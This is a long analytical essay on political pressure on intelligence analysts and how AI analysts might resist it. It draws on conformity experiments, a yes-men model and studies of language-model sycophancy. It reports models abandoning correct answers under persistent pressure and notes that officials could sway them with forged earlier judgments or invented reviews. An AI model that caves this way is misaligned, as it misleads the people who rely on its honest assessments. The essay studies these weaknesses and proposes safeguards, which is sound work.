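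An analyst who loses the argument can record a dissent under Directive 203, complain to an ombudsman, resign or testify to Congress. These options matter even when nobody uses them, because an official who pressures an analyst can't be sure the analyst will keep quiet.

### One ally against a group

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, measured how much difference a single ally makes. He put a student in a room with six to eight others and had each of them say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly following his instructions, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they agreed on a wrong answer.

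People comparing the lengths of lines without group pressure make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. When a group unanimously chose the wrong line, Asch's 123 subjects also chose wrongly 36.8 percent of the time. About a quarter never went along with the group, while some did on nearly every round. Asch then varied the size of the group and had some members disagree with the rest.

| Who opposed or supported the subject | Wrong answers |
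|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Six to eight opponents | 36.8% |
| A majority, with one partner who answered correctly | A quarter of the rate without the partner |
| A majority, with one dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |

The last row suggests that an ally doesn't have to be right to help. A dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority did still freed most subjects to give the correct answer. A dissenter whose choice fell between the majority's and the truth reduced the majority's effect by only about a third, and most of the remaining mistakes were mild. A colleague who suggests "unlikely" as a compromise might have a similar effect on an analyst who wrote "very unlikely."

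Losing an ally also had a strong effect. In one version of Asch's experiment, a partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he supported them, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. After he switched, the subjects gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when he left the room for an appointment. George Carver was a similar ally to Samuel Adams in the Vietnam dispute. He backed the higher troop count in January 1967 but bargained it away in September. Adams kept resisting, unlike most of Asch's deserted subjects.

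Asch's basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people in Bern, using five confederates, and found an error rate of 33 percent. Paying people for correct answers lowered it to 25 percent. Participants also conformed in 38 percent of their answers on political opinions. Franzen and Mader cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent, so Asch's own figure is somewhat high.

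However, rewards for accuracy may not help on hard questions, and intelligence questions are usually hard. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people in which payment reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. One explanation is that people who want to be right but can't work out the answer themselves have good reason to follow others.

Face-to-face pressure may also work better than written pressure. In another study they describe, 8 percent of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after reading information that contradicted it, and 38 percent did after a group discussion. The study had only 58 participants, but its result fits the way Komer pressured Carver, over dinner and in meetings as well as by cable. All the pressure on a model arrives as text, with no equivalent of a dinner.

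In Asch's experiments, people who started out independent rarely gave way later, even over a long series of rounds. In the SPINE benchmark, models often defended an answer for five or ten turns and then abandoned it. The comparison is limited because Asch's subjects were not analysts, the people opposing them had no power over them, and each round involved a new set of lines, whereas a persistent official returns to the same judgment.

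### Alone with the official

A model in a private chat has none of these supports unless the agency adds them. No partner contradicts the official, and no other office has to agree before the answer changes. The model can state its disagreement in a reply, but the official is the only reader and doesn't have to pass it on. It can't resign, and if it refuses to continue, the official can open another conversation.

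The official in a private chat is also a single opponent, and Asch's subjects gave in to a majority but were hardly moved by one person. However, the official can falsely claim that every other agency has already changed its view. Asch's subjects could see how many people disagreed with them, while a model with no access to the other agencies can't check the claim.

The pressure can also come from colleagues. In 2002 nearly every agency believed that Iraq possessed banned weapons, and an analyst with doubts faced something close to Asch's unanimous group. A model that works from the reports alone, without other analysts' opinions, might do better. It would lose that advantage if the agency put other offices' conclusions into its context.

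### How a reward for agreement changes reports

Career incentives can discourage honest analysis even when no superior wants flattery. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows this with an economic model of a firm. In the basic version, according to Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work harder to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate.

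Rewarding an employee for matching the boss's estimate is harmless as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Both are estimating the same thing, so the employee's best guess at the boss's number is an honest estimate of the true one. The reward becomes harmful once the employee gets a hint of the boss's view.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Let *a* be the variance of the error in an analyst's estimate, *b* the variance of the error in the boss's estimate, and *g* the variance of the error in the analyst's guess at what the boss believes. Suppose these errors are independent and normally distributed, the analyst has no other information, and the reward falls with the squared distance between the report and the boss's estimate. An honest analyst gives some weight to the guess, because the boss's view is evidence too. The honest weight is

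*a* / (*a* + *b* + *g*)

while the weight that earns the largest expected reward is

(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *g*)

Suppose the analyst's evidence points to 500,000 enemy troops and the boss seems to believe 300,000. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 4, so that the boss's estimate is much rougher. For a vague idea of the boss's view, let *g* be 15, and for a good idea let it be 1. (The variances are invented.)

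| What the analyst knows of the boss's view | Honest report | Report with the largest expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| A vague idea | 490,000 | 450,000 |
| A good idea | 467,000 | 333,000 |

When the analyst has a good idea of what the boss thinks, the rewarded report moves five-sixths of the way to the boss's number, even though the analyst has the better evidence. The boss also learns less from it, because a report near 300,000 mostly repeats what the boss already believed.

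Persistence gives the analyst this kind of hint. An official's first request for an assessment of the gang may be neutral. When the official asks again after reading "very unlikely," the analyst learns that the answer was unwelcome, and by the fourth request has a good idea of what the official wants. In the formula, each request lowers *g*, so the report can change without anyone threatening the analyst.

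Prendergast also concludes that a firm may do better by giving up performance pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and that bosses whose workers conform are likely to make more decisions themselves. The first conclusion supports protecting analysts' jobs and pay from the officials who read their work.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, replied that the real problem lies in government, because a company full of yes-men loses money and may go bankrupt, while a government agency gets no such automatic correction. Events do sometimes correct governments, as the Tet Offensive and the missing Iraqi weapons did, but these corrections come late, and many intelligence judgments never get one. In Prendergast's model, the boss rewards agreement because this kind of correction is missing.

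A language model has no salary to protect, but preference training puts its developer in a position much like the boss's. Raters who can't check an answer may also reward agreement, which teaches the model to favor whatever view the user's messages suggest. This incentive acts during training, before an official types anything, so the model's lack of a career doesn't remove it. Without a career, the model is also less selective about whom it agrees with. A human analyst has reason to defer to people who control promotions, while a model may defer just as readily to a junior aide with no authority.

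### Dismissals and clearances in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has given American analysts several reasons to fear for their careers, including the dismissals over the Tren de Aragua assessment. Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*, recounts the removal of General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, after an early report found that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Trump had already declared the sites completely destroyed.

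The administration has also revoked security clearances, which people need to do classified work for the government or its contractors. Curlee counts 51 former officers who lost theirs on the first day of the term and another 37 people in August 2025. Analysts and collectors reported more leak inquiries, unscheduled polygraph tests and abrupt performance reviews, according to Just Security, which notes that earlier administrations used similar tactics.

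Analysts' old work became a risk too. In 2026 the CIA announced that it had withdrawn biased reports to reinforce objectivity, and released redacted versions of three published between 2015 and 2021. An outside advisory board had flagged 19 reports for retraction or revision, and an internal review under Michael Ellis, the deputy director who announced the AI coworkers, also found that they fell short. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, by a former reviewer of the president's daily brief, argues that the three released reports make clear judgments, cite evidence and don't advocate any policy. On that view, the retractions teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

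The best evidence of how analysts feel about political pressure comes from an unpublished annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. Shane Harris described the latest results in *The Atlantic* in July 2026, relying on several unnamed people familiar with them. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as reporting that the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen "significantly" since Trump returned to office. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) quotes another passage, which says the revoked clearances had dispirited respondents.

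Harris gives no percentages and could not establish how many people responded. The survey is voluntary, so worried employees may have been more likely to answer. According to Al Jazeera, most respondents were satisfied with their direct managers and thought those managers still protected independent analysis. That suggests the pressure people felt came from above the agency's ordinary supervisors. A rise in concern also doesn't show how many judgments changed.

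In November 2026, three current and former officials described to Reuters analysts who avoid contradicting the White House. The officials did not name the topics, according to the report, which The Straits Times published as *‘Little lily pads’*. If an analyst avoids a conclusion before writing anything, an official doesn't have to press for a change. Counting pressured assessments or comparing early and late drafts would miss such a case.

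A week later, Jim Himes, the Democrat due to become chairman of the House intelligence committee, announced investigations into self-censorship and retaliatory firings. In The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, also a Reuters story, he said a survey required by law showed that the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes has a partisan interest in the finding, and the survey is not public, though he was trying to get other internal reporting declassified.

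The White House did not respond to Reuters. The CIA's spokeswoman, Liz Lyons, told *The Atlantic* that the agency was committed to independent analysis and pointed to recent successful operations. More broadly, the administration says it is removing political bias that earlier leaders had allowed. When Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's managers and moved the council to her own headquarters, a spokesperson said the purpose was to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

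Some evidence supports the claim that bias predates Trump. The Intercept (2024) summarizes a RAND study in which John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, recalled Obama-era superiors telling analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of administration policy. Analysts also left out topics whose results might displease those superiors. This weakens any suggestion that analysts were free of career pressure before 2025, but it doesn't explain why dismissing people over an assessment would make the next one more objective.

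The conflict has also weakened coordination. The CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, although an official cited in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) says the agency has recently resumed co-authoring some of them. Morgan Muir, who held a senior intelligence post under President Biden, told Reuters that officials could now each "pick their own lily pad to listen to," meaning that an official who dislikes one agency's answer can look for another's, with less chance that the two agencies have argued out their differences. The director's office told Reuters that output remained close to its historical level.

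A model has no security clearance to lose, nobody can follow it home, and dismissing its human colleagues doesn't change its answer through fear. This is an advantage where leaders are willing to punish analysts. A threat typed into a conversation becomes part of the context and may affect the next reply, as emotional appeals seemed to do in SPINE, but the official can't back it up with a punishment. The official would have to repeat the threat in each new conversation, whereas one public dismissal can influence thousands of analysts for years.

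### Other models as colleagues

An agency could give a model something like colleagues by having other models review its answers. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five models wrongly accepts a change from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" on 20 percent of questions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts the change on about 6 percent of questions, and all five accept it on about one in 3,000. If they always fail on the same questions, the five together are no better than one.

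Real models seem to fall in between. In Baumann and colleagues' study of research labels, the models' mistakes were not independent, so a panel of different models would probably share many errors, and copies of a single model would probably share even more. An agency that runs one product five times gets some protection against random variation, but very little against a bias that training put into every copy.

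Requiring all five reviewers to agree can also block justified revisions. If a new intercept justifies the revision and each reviewer independently recognizes this 90 percent of the time, all five will do so only 59 percent of the time. Human coordination has the same problem, because a stubborn office can block a correction as easily as a distortion.

The reviewers may also influence one another. In Kelley and Riedl's debates between two copies of one model, a single opponent made some defenders switch sides. These debates can't show how a mixed panel with a file of reports would behave, but they give an agency reason to be careful about letting reviewers argue until they agree, since the one that gives up may have been right.

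A safer arrangement would collect each reviewer's answer before it sees the others, and keep the official's complaints out of the reviewers' contexts. Asch's results also suggest showing the first model a dissenting review before it answers an objection, because one ally helped people so much. An experiment would be needed to show whether an ally in the context helps a model as much. The official could also use reviews to sway the model, by pasting in invented ones that favor the wanted answer.

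Human reviewers would restore more of the protection that a private chat with an AI analyst lacks, because a person who sees the exchange can complain to the ombudsman or refuse to put their name to the result. But reviewers have careers, so adding them also brings back the fear of professional harm, which the model didn't have.

### Replacing or retuning the model

The closest thing a model has to a professional reputation is its developer's reputation. A company that sells to intelligence agencies benefits from being known for accurate analysis, and it could lose customers in a public scandal over a model that tells officials what they want to hear. But it also has an incentive to make the model agreeable, because customers may prefer that. The developer may also never see a classified conversation, in which case it can't defend a particular judgment as an analyst would.

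An agency's leaders can change an AI analyst they dislike in minutes by rewriting the operator's instructions that precede every conversation. They can also train the model further on answers they prefer, or buy a different one. Each of these changes affects every later conversation, while a leader who wants the same result from human analysts has to replace or frighten them. The CIA also plans to have its AI coworkers compare drafts against tradecraft standards, according to the trade publication Government Executive. If leaders altered what the software treats as objective, the change would affect every draft it checks, including those that humans wrote.

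Usually only an organization's leaders can have a model replaced or retrained. Someone in a policy office who wants one sentence changed by Thursday has no control over the agency's software, and retraining requires engineers, who would know what they had been told to do. A model also doesn't foresee replacement and give in to prevent it, as a human analyst might. The pressure falls on the developer, which can make its next version more agreeable if it thinks unwelcome answers are losing it business.

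In 2026, the American government moved to replace Anthropic's models after a dispute over how it could use them. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to ease its restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic declined, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk," and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools. By April, Anthropic had challenged the move in court. Government Executive connects the order to those two restrictions and mentions no intelligence assessment, so the episode isn't evidence that officials replaced a model because it produced an unwelcome judgment.

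It does show that a large customer can threaten a developer with losing the whole federal market, and that a developer may refuse anyway. A customer could in principle make the same threat after a dispute over what a model concludes. Ellis did not name Anthropic in his April speech, but he warned that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI, and he wants the agency to buy from several vendors. The agency could then have models from different developers check each other's answers, but officials could also try one model after another until they got the answer they wanted.

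## Attachment to an earlier judgment

An analyst who has put "very unlikely" in writing has a reason to defend that judgment regardless of the evidence, because changing it can look like admitting a mistake. In experiments, language models also favor their earlier answers, at least while they can see them, even though they have no pride or record to protect.

### Writing a judgment down

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) measured how well a written commitment protects people from pressure. In a version of Asch's line-matching task with three opponents, 101 students each judged two series of 18 comparisons. The opponents agreed on a wrong answer in 12 comparisons per series, so each student had 24 chances to go along with them.

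In the face-to-face version, the opponents were confederates who spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and watched lights that supposedly showed what the others had chosen. Before seeing or hearing the other answers, some students wrote nothing, and the rest wrote down their own judgment in one of three ways.

| What the student wrote on first | Mean errors out of 24, face to face | Mean errors out of 24, anonymous |
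|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| A pad that the student erased after each round | not tested | 3.90 |
| An unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| A signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

When students faced each other, writing their judgments on an unsigned sheet of paper cut the error rate from about 30 percent to 7 percent. Signing the sheet didn't reduce errors further, although Deutsch and Gerard had expected commitment to be stronger when other people knew about it. They suspected that students still felt somebody might read the unsigned sheets. The results for the erasable pad fit that explanation, because students knew nobody would see what they wrote on it, and using it reduced errors less than half as much as using paper did.

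A published assessment commits an analyst to a judgment, much as the sheets of paper did, because readers already have a copy and Directive 203 requires an explanation for any change. A draft that nobody else has read is more like the erasable pad. An official therefore has a better chance of changing a judgment by pressing before publication, as MACV did during the two months of drafting in 1967.

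Commitment has limits, though. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theater tickets to the most accurate groups, students who had written nothing made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as similar students with no shared prize. An official who appeals to analysts as members of the same team may be using similar pressure. Students who began with the harder series, judging the lines from memory, also made more errors over the whole session. Deutsch and Gerard thought giving in once had made it easier to give in again.

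### When the first judgment is wrong

Those students could see which line was correct, so keeping to their first answer nearly always helped them. But analysts often form a first judgment from thin or ambiguous reporting. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to identify a picture as it came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier picture needed it to become sharper than the others did before they recognized it, apparently because their early wrong guesses interfered. Heuer thought this helped explain why an analyst new to a country sometimes notices what colleagues with ten years' experience have missed.

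In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation, and the shah fled five months later. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the agency, found that analysts had assumed the shah would crush the protests if they seriously threatened him (*Why Intelligence Fails*, 2010). When he held back, they inferred that the threat was not serious. Each week without a crackdown therefore seemed to support the original judgment, and events could disprove it only when it was too late for a warning. Analysts of Iraqi weapons similarly treated contrary evidence as proof of concealment.

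Analysts tend to cling to their earlier judgments, even unpublished ones, a tendency psychologists call belief perseverance. Publishing a judgment also makes it embarrassing to reverse, because others can see the change. Both make it harder for an official to wear the analyst down, but also harder for an official who has noticed a real mistake to get it corrected.

### Hiding a model's first answer from it

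Researchers can test how a language model's earlier answer affects its later judgment by removing that answer from the context, whereas psychologists can't erase a person's memory of an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx."

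Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its first answer in 13.1 percent of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

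The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Let *p* be its initial confidence in its answer and *r* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, the confidence should become

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

A model that is 80 percent confident in its answer and receives opposing advice from an adviser with 70 percent accuracy should drop to about 63 percent and keep its answer. When Gemma wasn't shown its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would drop to about 37 percent, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

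An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, so the formula leaves *p* unchanged. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer and its initial confidence was below about 77 percent, it switched answers more than half the time after such advice. An official who says only "that's wrong" gives the model similarly little information.

Gemma's attachment to a visible answer offset much of its oversensitivity to criticism. After opposing advice, it was too confident in its first answer by about 9 percentage points on average when that answer was visible, and too doubtful of it by 30 points when it was hidden.

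Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment in GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma model. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which tested 19 models on other tasks, also found that models can favor their initial choices. All these models are now well behind the best ones, and choosing between two latitudes takes much less reasoning than assessing a government's links to a gang.

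### The author or the argument

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible first answer had come from another model, its attachment to that answer disappeared. It changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. They concluded that Gemma had favored its first answer because the answer was its own, not simply because it was in the text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this. Six newer open models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical ones supplied by a user.

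Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found instead that a correct worked answer helped the model Qwen3.5-27B resist a wrong claim, whether Ni presented the answer as the model's own earlier turn or as another participant's solution. Ni took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, showed it a correct worked answer it had given earlier, and then told it that another participant had chosen a wrong option. The worked answer removed most of the claim's effect when the claim came alone, and about half when it came with a persuasive false argument.

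The most likely explanation for the difference is that Kumaran's model was given only a letter, while Ni's model was also given the reasoning. A letter from an unknown source is easy to discount, but an argument can be persuasive even if someone else wrote it. Ni cites an experiment by Huang (2026) that fits this explanation, in which a correct derivation protected an answer but the bare result did not. An earlier judgment probably needs to come with its reasons to give an AI analyst much protection.

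### Essays about Vladimir Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own writing would change its later opinions. People who argue for a position they don't hold often move toward it, especially if they believe they chose to argue for it. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. They then told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, and had it rate him on four questions.

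The ratings still followed the essay. In the larger of two studies, with 900 runs, the average ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays were 3.2 standard deviations apart when the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular kind, and 4.2 apart when they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the effect of choice. These gaps are far larger than those in human studies, but repeated runs of one model probably vary less than a group of people does, which would inflate gaps measured in standard deviations.

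Lehr and colleagues interpreted the effect of choice as a sign of something that functions like a human sense of self. Cummins and colleagues objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that small features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers even if the model has no sense of self. In their test, an essay changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data refuted the objection.

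Both sides agree that an essay in the context can change what the model says next, so it makes little difference to an official which side is right. The official could ask for the strongest case that the government directs the gang, a legitimate exercise in alternative analysis, and then ask for a fresh assessment in the same conversation. If newer models behave like GPT-4o, telling them to disregard the one-sided case may not be enough. A reset would help the agency by removing that case from the context.

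### Attachment without consequences

The closest human parallel to a model's attachment is the erasable pad. The student could see the note while deciding, but nobody would read it afterward. Under the same anonymous conditions, the pad reduced errors by about a third, while either kind of paper reduced them by more than three-quarters. A model's earlier answer is likewise visible during the conversation and gone from its context after a reset. Gemma was still less likely to change its answer when the earlier one was visible, even though it had nothing to lose by changing it.

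Human analysts also have a reason to resist pressure to change a judgment if they expect to have to explain later why they abandoned it. A model has no such reason, and even if it reads its earlier assessment, it faces no consequences for contradicting it.

Seeing its earlier answer also isn't enough to keep a model from giving in during a long argument. In SPINE, the commercial models could see every earlier reply in which they had defended the correct fact, yet by turn 25 they had abandoned it on most of the false-presupposition questions, though their reasoning traces often still contained the right answer. Once a model concedes, the concession is in its context too. If the model treats the concession as its own earlier answer, attachment to that answer starts to help the official, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students seemed to give in more easily after doing so once.

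### Giving a model its earlier assessment

An agency could partly make up for the missing commitment by adding the published assessment and its reasons to every new conversation about the gang. The model could then compare its new answer with the old one and explain any difference, as Directive 203 requires of human analysts. The agency's software would have to insert the document automatically, because an official who controls the context could leave it out or paste in a forged version.

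Forging a model's earlier judgment might work better than one would expect. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma still kept the planted answer in about a quarter of trials, averaged over the different kinds of advice. An intelligence judgment is much harder to check than whether a number is even.

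Supplying a genuine assessment would also make mistakes in it harder to correct. When Ni told the model the right answer after it had answered wrongly, the model corrected 80 percent of its mistakes if it couldn't see its wrong answer, but only 23 percent if it could see that answer and the reasoning behind it. Part of that loss is acceptable in intelligence work, because an answer stated without support provides no more evidence when it is right than when it is wrong. But the model was wrong in all these cases, and seeing its old reasoning evidently did not help it find the mistake.

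The effect extends beyond a model's own work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model reviewed labels that had already been assigned to a set of cases. It corrected 21.6 percent of the errors when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11.3 percent when it saw the label along with other information about the case. In a separate set, it matched a wrong label in about one in ten of the answers it would otherwise have got right. The other information may account for some of this.

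An agency might try to avoid this problem by telling the model to change an earlier judgment only for a stated reason. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested a nearly identical instruction on 23 open models, each facing a unanimous group of other models. On a broad test of knowledge, the instruction made models 4.9 points more likely to keep a right answer when the group was wrong, but 10.7 points less likely to accept a correction when the group was right. The most protective instruction raised the first rate by 7.9 points and lowered the second by 15.3.

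At those rates, standing firm improves accuracy only if at least about two-thirds of the challenged answers are right (15.3 ÷ 23.2). Five different instructions produced roughly the same trade-off between caving and self-correction. Hussain and Nielbo explain that the model can't distinguish a confident group that is wrong from one that is right, so the wording of an instruction alone can't teach it which to trust.

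Asking the models to reason step by step first was the only method that improved both rates, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. The models kept 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more of the corrections. On questions that depended on recalling facts, neither rate improved measurably. The gang assessment again falls somewhere between these two kinds of question.

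How the agency presents the old assessment could also affect how strongly the model holds to it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that a model became less overconfident when the researchers presented its answer as the user's. Ni's results suggest that the reasoning would still offer protection if the assessment were attributed to someone else. The agency could therefore label the assessment as a document for review, without saying that the model wrote it. The agency's own name would probably still add some weight, because Ni found that the model followed a wrong claim at least 10 points more often when the claim came from a professor or the session's organizer than when it came from another participant.

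Hussain and Nielbo recommend having a model work out its own answer, when it can, before it sees what others think. An agency could apply this by asking the model for a new judgment from the reports alone, recording it, and only then showing the model the published assessment. If the two disagree, the model would have to explain the difference, and a human analyst would decide which to sign.

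## Rerunning the question without the pressure

An agency can also get a fresh judgment from a model after an official has pressed for a change, because a reviewer can start over with the model just as the official can. Nobody could find out what George Carver would have concluded about Vietnamese troop numbers if Robert Komer had never lobbied him, because Carver couldn't forget the cables and the dinner. With a model, a reviewer can rerun the same question on the same version with the same evidence and leave out the official's objections.

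### Forty reruns of one question

Suppose an official submits a model's assessment that a foreign government "likely" directs the gang. To check it, a reviewer needs the same version of the model, the file of reports it worked from, and its settings, including the operator's instructions and the temperature. The reviewer writes a neutral question, such as "How likely is it that the government directs the group?", asks it repeatedly in new conversations with memory turned off, and counts how often the model gives the submitted answer. The reviewer should set the number of runs and the rule for counting answers beforehand, because a reviewer who can choose when to stop could also keep asking until the preferred result appears.

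Two of 40 runs produce "likely" or something stronger. That is 5 percent, but with such a small sample, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent, which is the 95 percent interval. The table gives the same kind of interval for other results.

| Clean reruns that support the submitted answer | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| 2 of 40 | 5% | 1–17% |
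| 10 of 40 | 25% | 14–40% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |

The reviewer can conclude that this model rarely answers "likely" when given this evidence and this question. That doesn't prove the official applied pressure, since about one honest request in 20 would produce the same answer by chance. But an official willing to ask 20 times would get "likely" at least once in 64 percent of cases (1 − 0.95²⁰), about 13 times the chance with a single request.

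But if few officials search, most of the unusual answers will still come from honest requests. Suppose, for illustration, that officials search in this way for 20 of every 1,000 assessments, and that each run has a 5 percent chance of giving the unusual answer. About 13 of the searches succeed, and about 49 of the 980 honest requests produce an equally unusual answer. So only about one in five unusual answers comes from a search.

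The official may also have changed the model's answer legitimately, by supplying a newly intercepted order or correcting a misread date. A clean rerun leaves out everything the official contributed, so the reviewer can add any such evidence to the file and run the question again. If 32 of 40 runs now return "likely," the new evidence explains the submitted answer.

If the agency kept the conversation, the reviewer can also restore the official's objections and see how much they matter. A jump from two runs in 40 without the objections to 30 in 40 with them would be strong evidence that the objections changed the answer.

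Reruns are less informative when pressure has moved the answer only a little. If 16 of 40 runs without pressure produce "unlikely" and the rest produce "very unlikely", an official who pressed the model until it answered "unlikely" has submitted an answer that is also common without pressure.

### Why identical requests produce different answers

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, identical requests often get different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to the varying load on the server.

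Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The differences are tiny, but if two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable, and everything after that word may then differ.

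The company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City." When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

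This variation does little harm to a clean rerun, which measures the spread of answers and doesn't depend on getting the same text twice. If a model at temperature zero repeated itself perfectly, 40 runs would give no more information than one. The reviewer should therefore keep the temperature of the original run.

Exact repetition lets a second reviewer check the first one's count. It requires a seed, a number that fixes the software's random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed deals with the randomness in choosing words, while calculations that don't depend on the batch deal with the numerical variation. A reviewer with both could run the question with 40 different seeds and record each seed. The answers would still vary, but anyone with the same setup could reproduce every one.

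### Where exact repetition is available in 2026

Agencies can already get exact repetition for some open models, which anyone can download and run. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a mode that provides it in SGLang, a program for running these models. vLLM, a similar program, has one too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that needs particular chips, and lists the tested models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

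The modes don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of each program's mode to see whether they calculated exactly the same numbers when the same text arrived under different conditions, such as alone or in a batch. Three of the four configurations matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B, though a mismatch in the numbers doesn't always change the words. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list, and an agency shouldn't rely on the mode for a model that nobody has tested. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

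Speed is another obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exact repetition could cut a server's output by 56 percent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower calculations too. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly limit the technique to debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports a method that is 15 to 324 percent faster than the standard method. A reviewer needs the technique only for verification, and can run a few dozen repetitions overnight on a separate machine.

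All these tools require the model's weights. An agency that uses a company's closed model can rerun a question exactly only if the company offers a way to do so.

### Versions that change or disappear

The original model must also still be available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tried to repeat a September 2025 test a year later. In the original test, four models decided how much to invest in the same startup pitch, with only the founder's name and university varying. By the time of the repeat, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. Only a dated version of GPT-4.1 remained, and Facchini sent it identical prompts.

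The model's pattern of bias had changed. It still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but this preference was about four-fifths as strong as before, and a preference for French names appeared to vanish. The evidence for a change comes from the pattern as a whole (p = 0.005), since no single difference survived the strictest correction for multiple tests. Facchini couldn't tell whether the provider had altered the model itself or only the way it ran.

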